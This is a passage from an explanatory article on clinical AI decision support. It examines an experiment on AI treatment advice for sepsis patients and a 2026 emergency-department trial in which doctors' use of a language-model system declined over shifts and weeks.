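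The main comparison is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers had planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. The planned analysis gave the same pattern, but the advantage over options to avoid was smaller and only just significant (p = 0.049). One supplementary analysis, which adjusted for the quality of the advice and counted any "good enough" plan, found that the single recommendation beat having no AI. Because this was one favourable result among several analyses, it is a reason to repeat the experiment rather than to assume a benefit.

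Physicians with a recommendation reached 56.3%, 24.5 percentage points above the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Most of that gap reflects what physicians could do without AI, because unaided physicians were already 15.3 points above that 31.8%. The advice may have added the remaining 9.2 points.

### How poor advice could help

The researchers looked for an explanation by arranging the plans on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. They counted a plan as adjacent to the recommendation if it matched on one treatment and differed by one step on the other, such as the same amount of fluid but one vasopressor instead of none.

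Some physicians simply followed the advice. Physicians who saw the advice chose the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians. The increase wasn't significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests some over-reliance.

Others adapted the advice by choosing a plan adjacent to the recommended one. The share choosing an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the advice was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was significant. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

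The woman with the kidney infection shows how this could work. The system could recommend only 12 plans, none of which depended on how she responded to treatment. Yet physicians who saw its recommendation became 24 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that did, which was to give a little fluid and start a vasopressor only if the fluid failed.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient, and that they then moved partway towards the recommendation. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again, and five of them had seen the single recommendation. One said it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. Lists of options caused more confusion. One physician was frustrated by opposing suggestions with similar confidence, and 23 in the third group would rather have known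 what to do than what to avoid.

The theory is plausible, but the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result. It also depends on the cases used. In these cases, poor advice was often one step away from a good plan, so moving partway towards the advice helped. If the system had been wrong about both fluid and vasopressors, the same habit could have led physicians to a worse plan than their own.

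### What the experiment says about explanations

The experiment did not compare advice with and without an explanation. Even the single-recommendation screen included a general reason for the advice. It showed a treatment, with its risk of death described as low compared with other treatments, based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients. The screen did not show what made those patients similar, how many had received the recommended plan, or which findings in this patient supported it.

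The result therefore can't show that explanations are unnecessary, or that a fuller one would have helped. It suggests that physicians who know the field and have a detailed case to re-examine can reason with advice that comes with very little justification. The chest radiologists in the study by Lebovitz and colleagues reasoned in a similar way about unexplained circles on a scan.

The experiment also didn't test evaluative AI, because its lists ranked treatments by predicted risk, while an evaluative system would give the evidence for and against each. It shows only that offering several options isn't enough to improve decisions.

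Of the 158 physicians who left comments, 23 still wanted a causal explanation of the advice. This request was equally common among those who saw the lists and those who saw a single recommendation. Another 13 wanted references to published research. Such information may have helped, but no one in the experiment received it.

### Advice that nobody opens

Physicians in an experiment have agreed to look at the system's advice, but emergency doctors can choose not to open the system at all. A 2026 trial published in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department for four weeks. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, a decision support system built from several language models, while the other unit worked as usual.

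In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of their cases over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes shorter with the system, but that difference could have been due to chance.

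Use also fell within each shift. Every extra hour on duty cut the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. If a doctor had an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift, that chance would be about 21% four hours later:

odds after four hours = 1 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.27, and 0.27 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 21%

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also have more patients to manage later in a shift, or may already have made the decisions they wanted help with. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the decline over four weeks, since doctors were presumably no more tired in the last week than in the first. They may have lost interest once the system was no longer new, or learned that it seldom told them anything they didn't know. Poor advice is a less likely reason, given the reviewers' ratings.

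Doctors remained selective about when they used the system. The odds of opening it were about three times as high when the case involved a radiology consultation. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of using advice against what they expect to gain, as they did in the maze experiments. If so, longer explanations could reduce use late in a shift, unless they saved the doctor work elsewhere. The trial didn't vary the explanations, so it can't test this.

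Accountability may also make emergency doctors reluctant to use AI systems. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, a researcher played the part of an automated system that suggested diagnoses to emergency physicians as they assessed new arrivals. The physicians were hesitant to adopt it, wanted more evidence about how it worked and what it achieved, and tended to think other doctors would benefit from it more than they would.

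They also wanted the system to read the patient's record but insisted that its suggestions stay out of that record. This may be because a recorded list of ten diagnoses would leave a doctor answerable for every one she hadn't pursued. Brodeur's comparison of a model with doctors on real emergency cases couldn't be used to examine this concern, because the model's answers were not used in anyone's care.

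Evidence from working emergency departments is still limited. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only eight of the 20 studies it reviewed had tested a system in live or prospective use. Some reported large gains, such as faster treatment of heart attacks and eight times as many detected cases of hepatitis C. Those systems detected specific conditions for which staff already knew the next step. A sepsis alert is harder to act on, because the doctor may still have to work out whether the patient has sepsis, which test to order and how much fluid to give.
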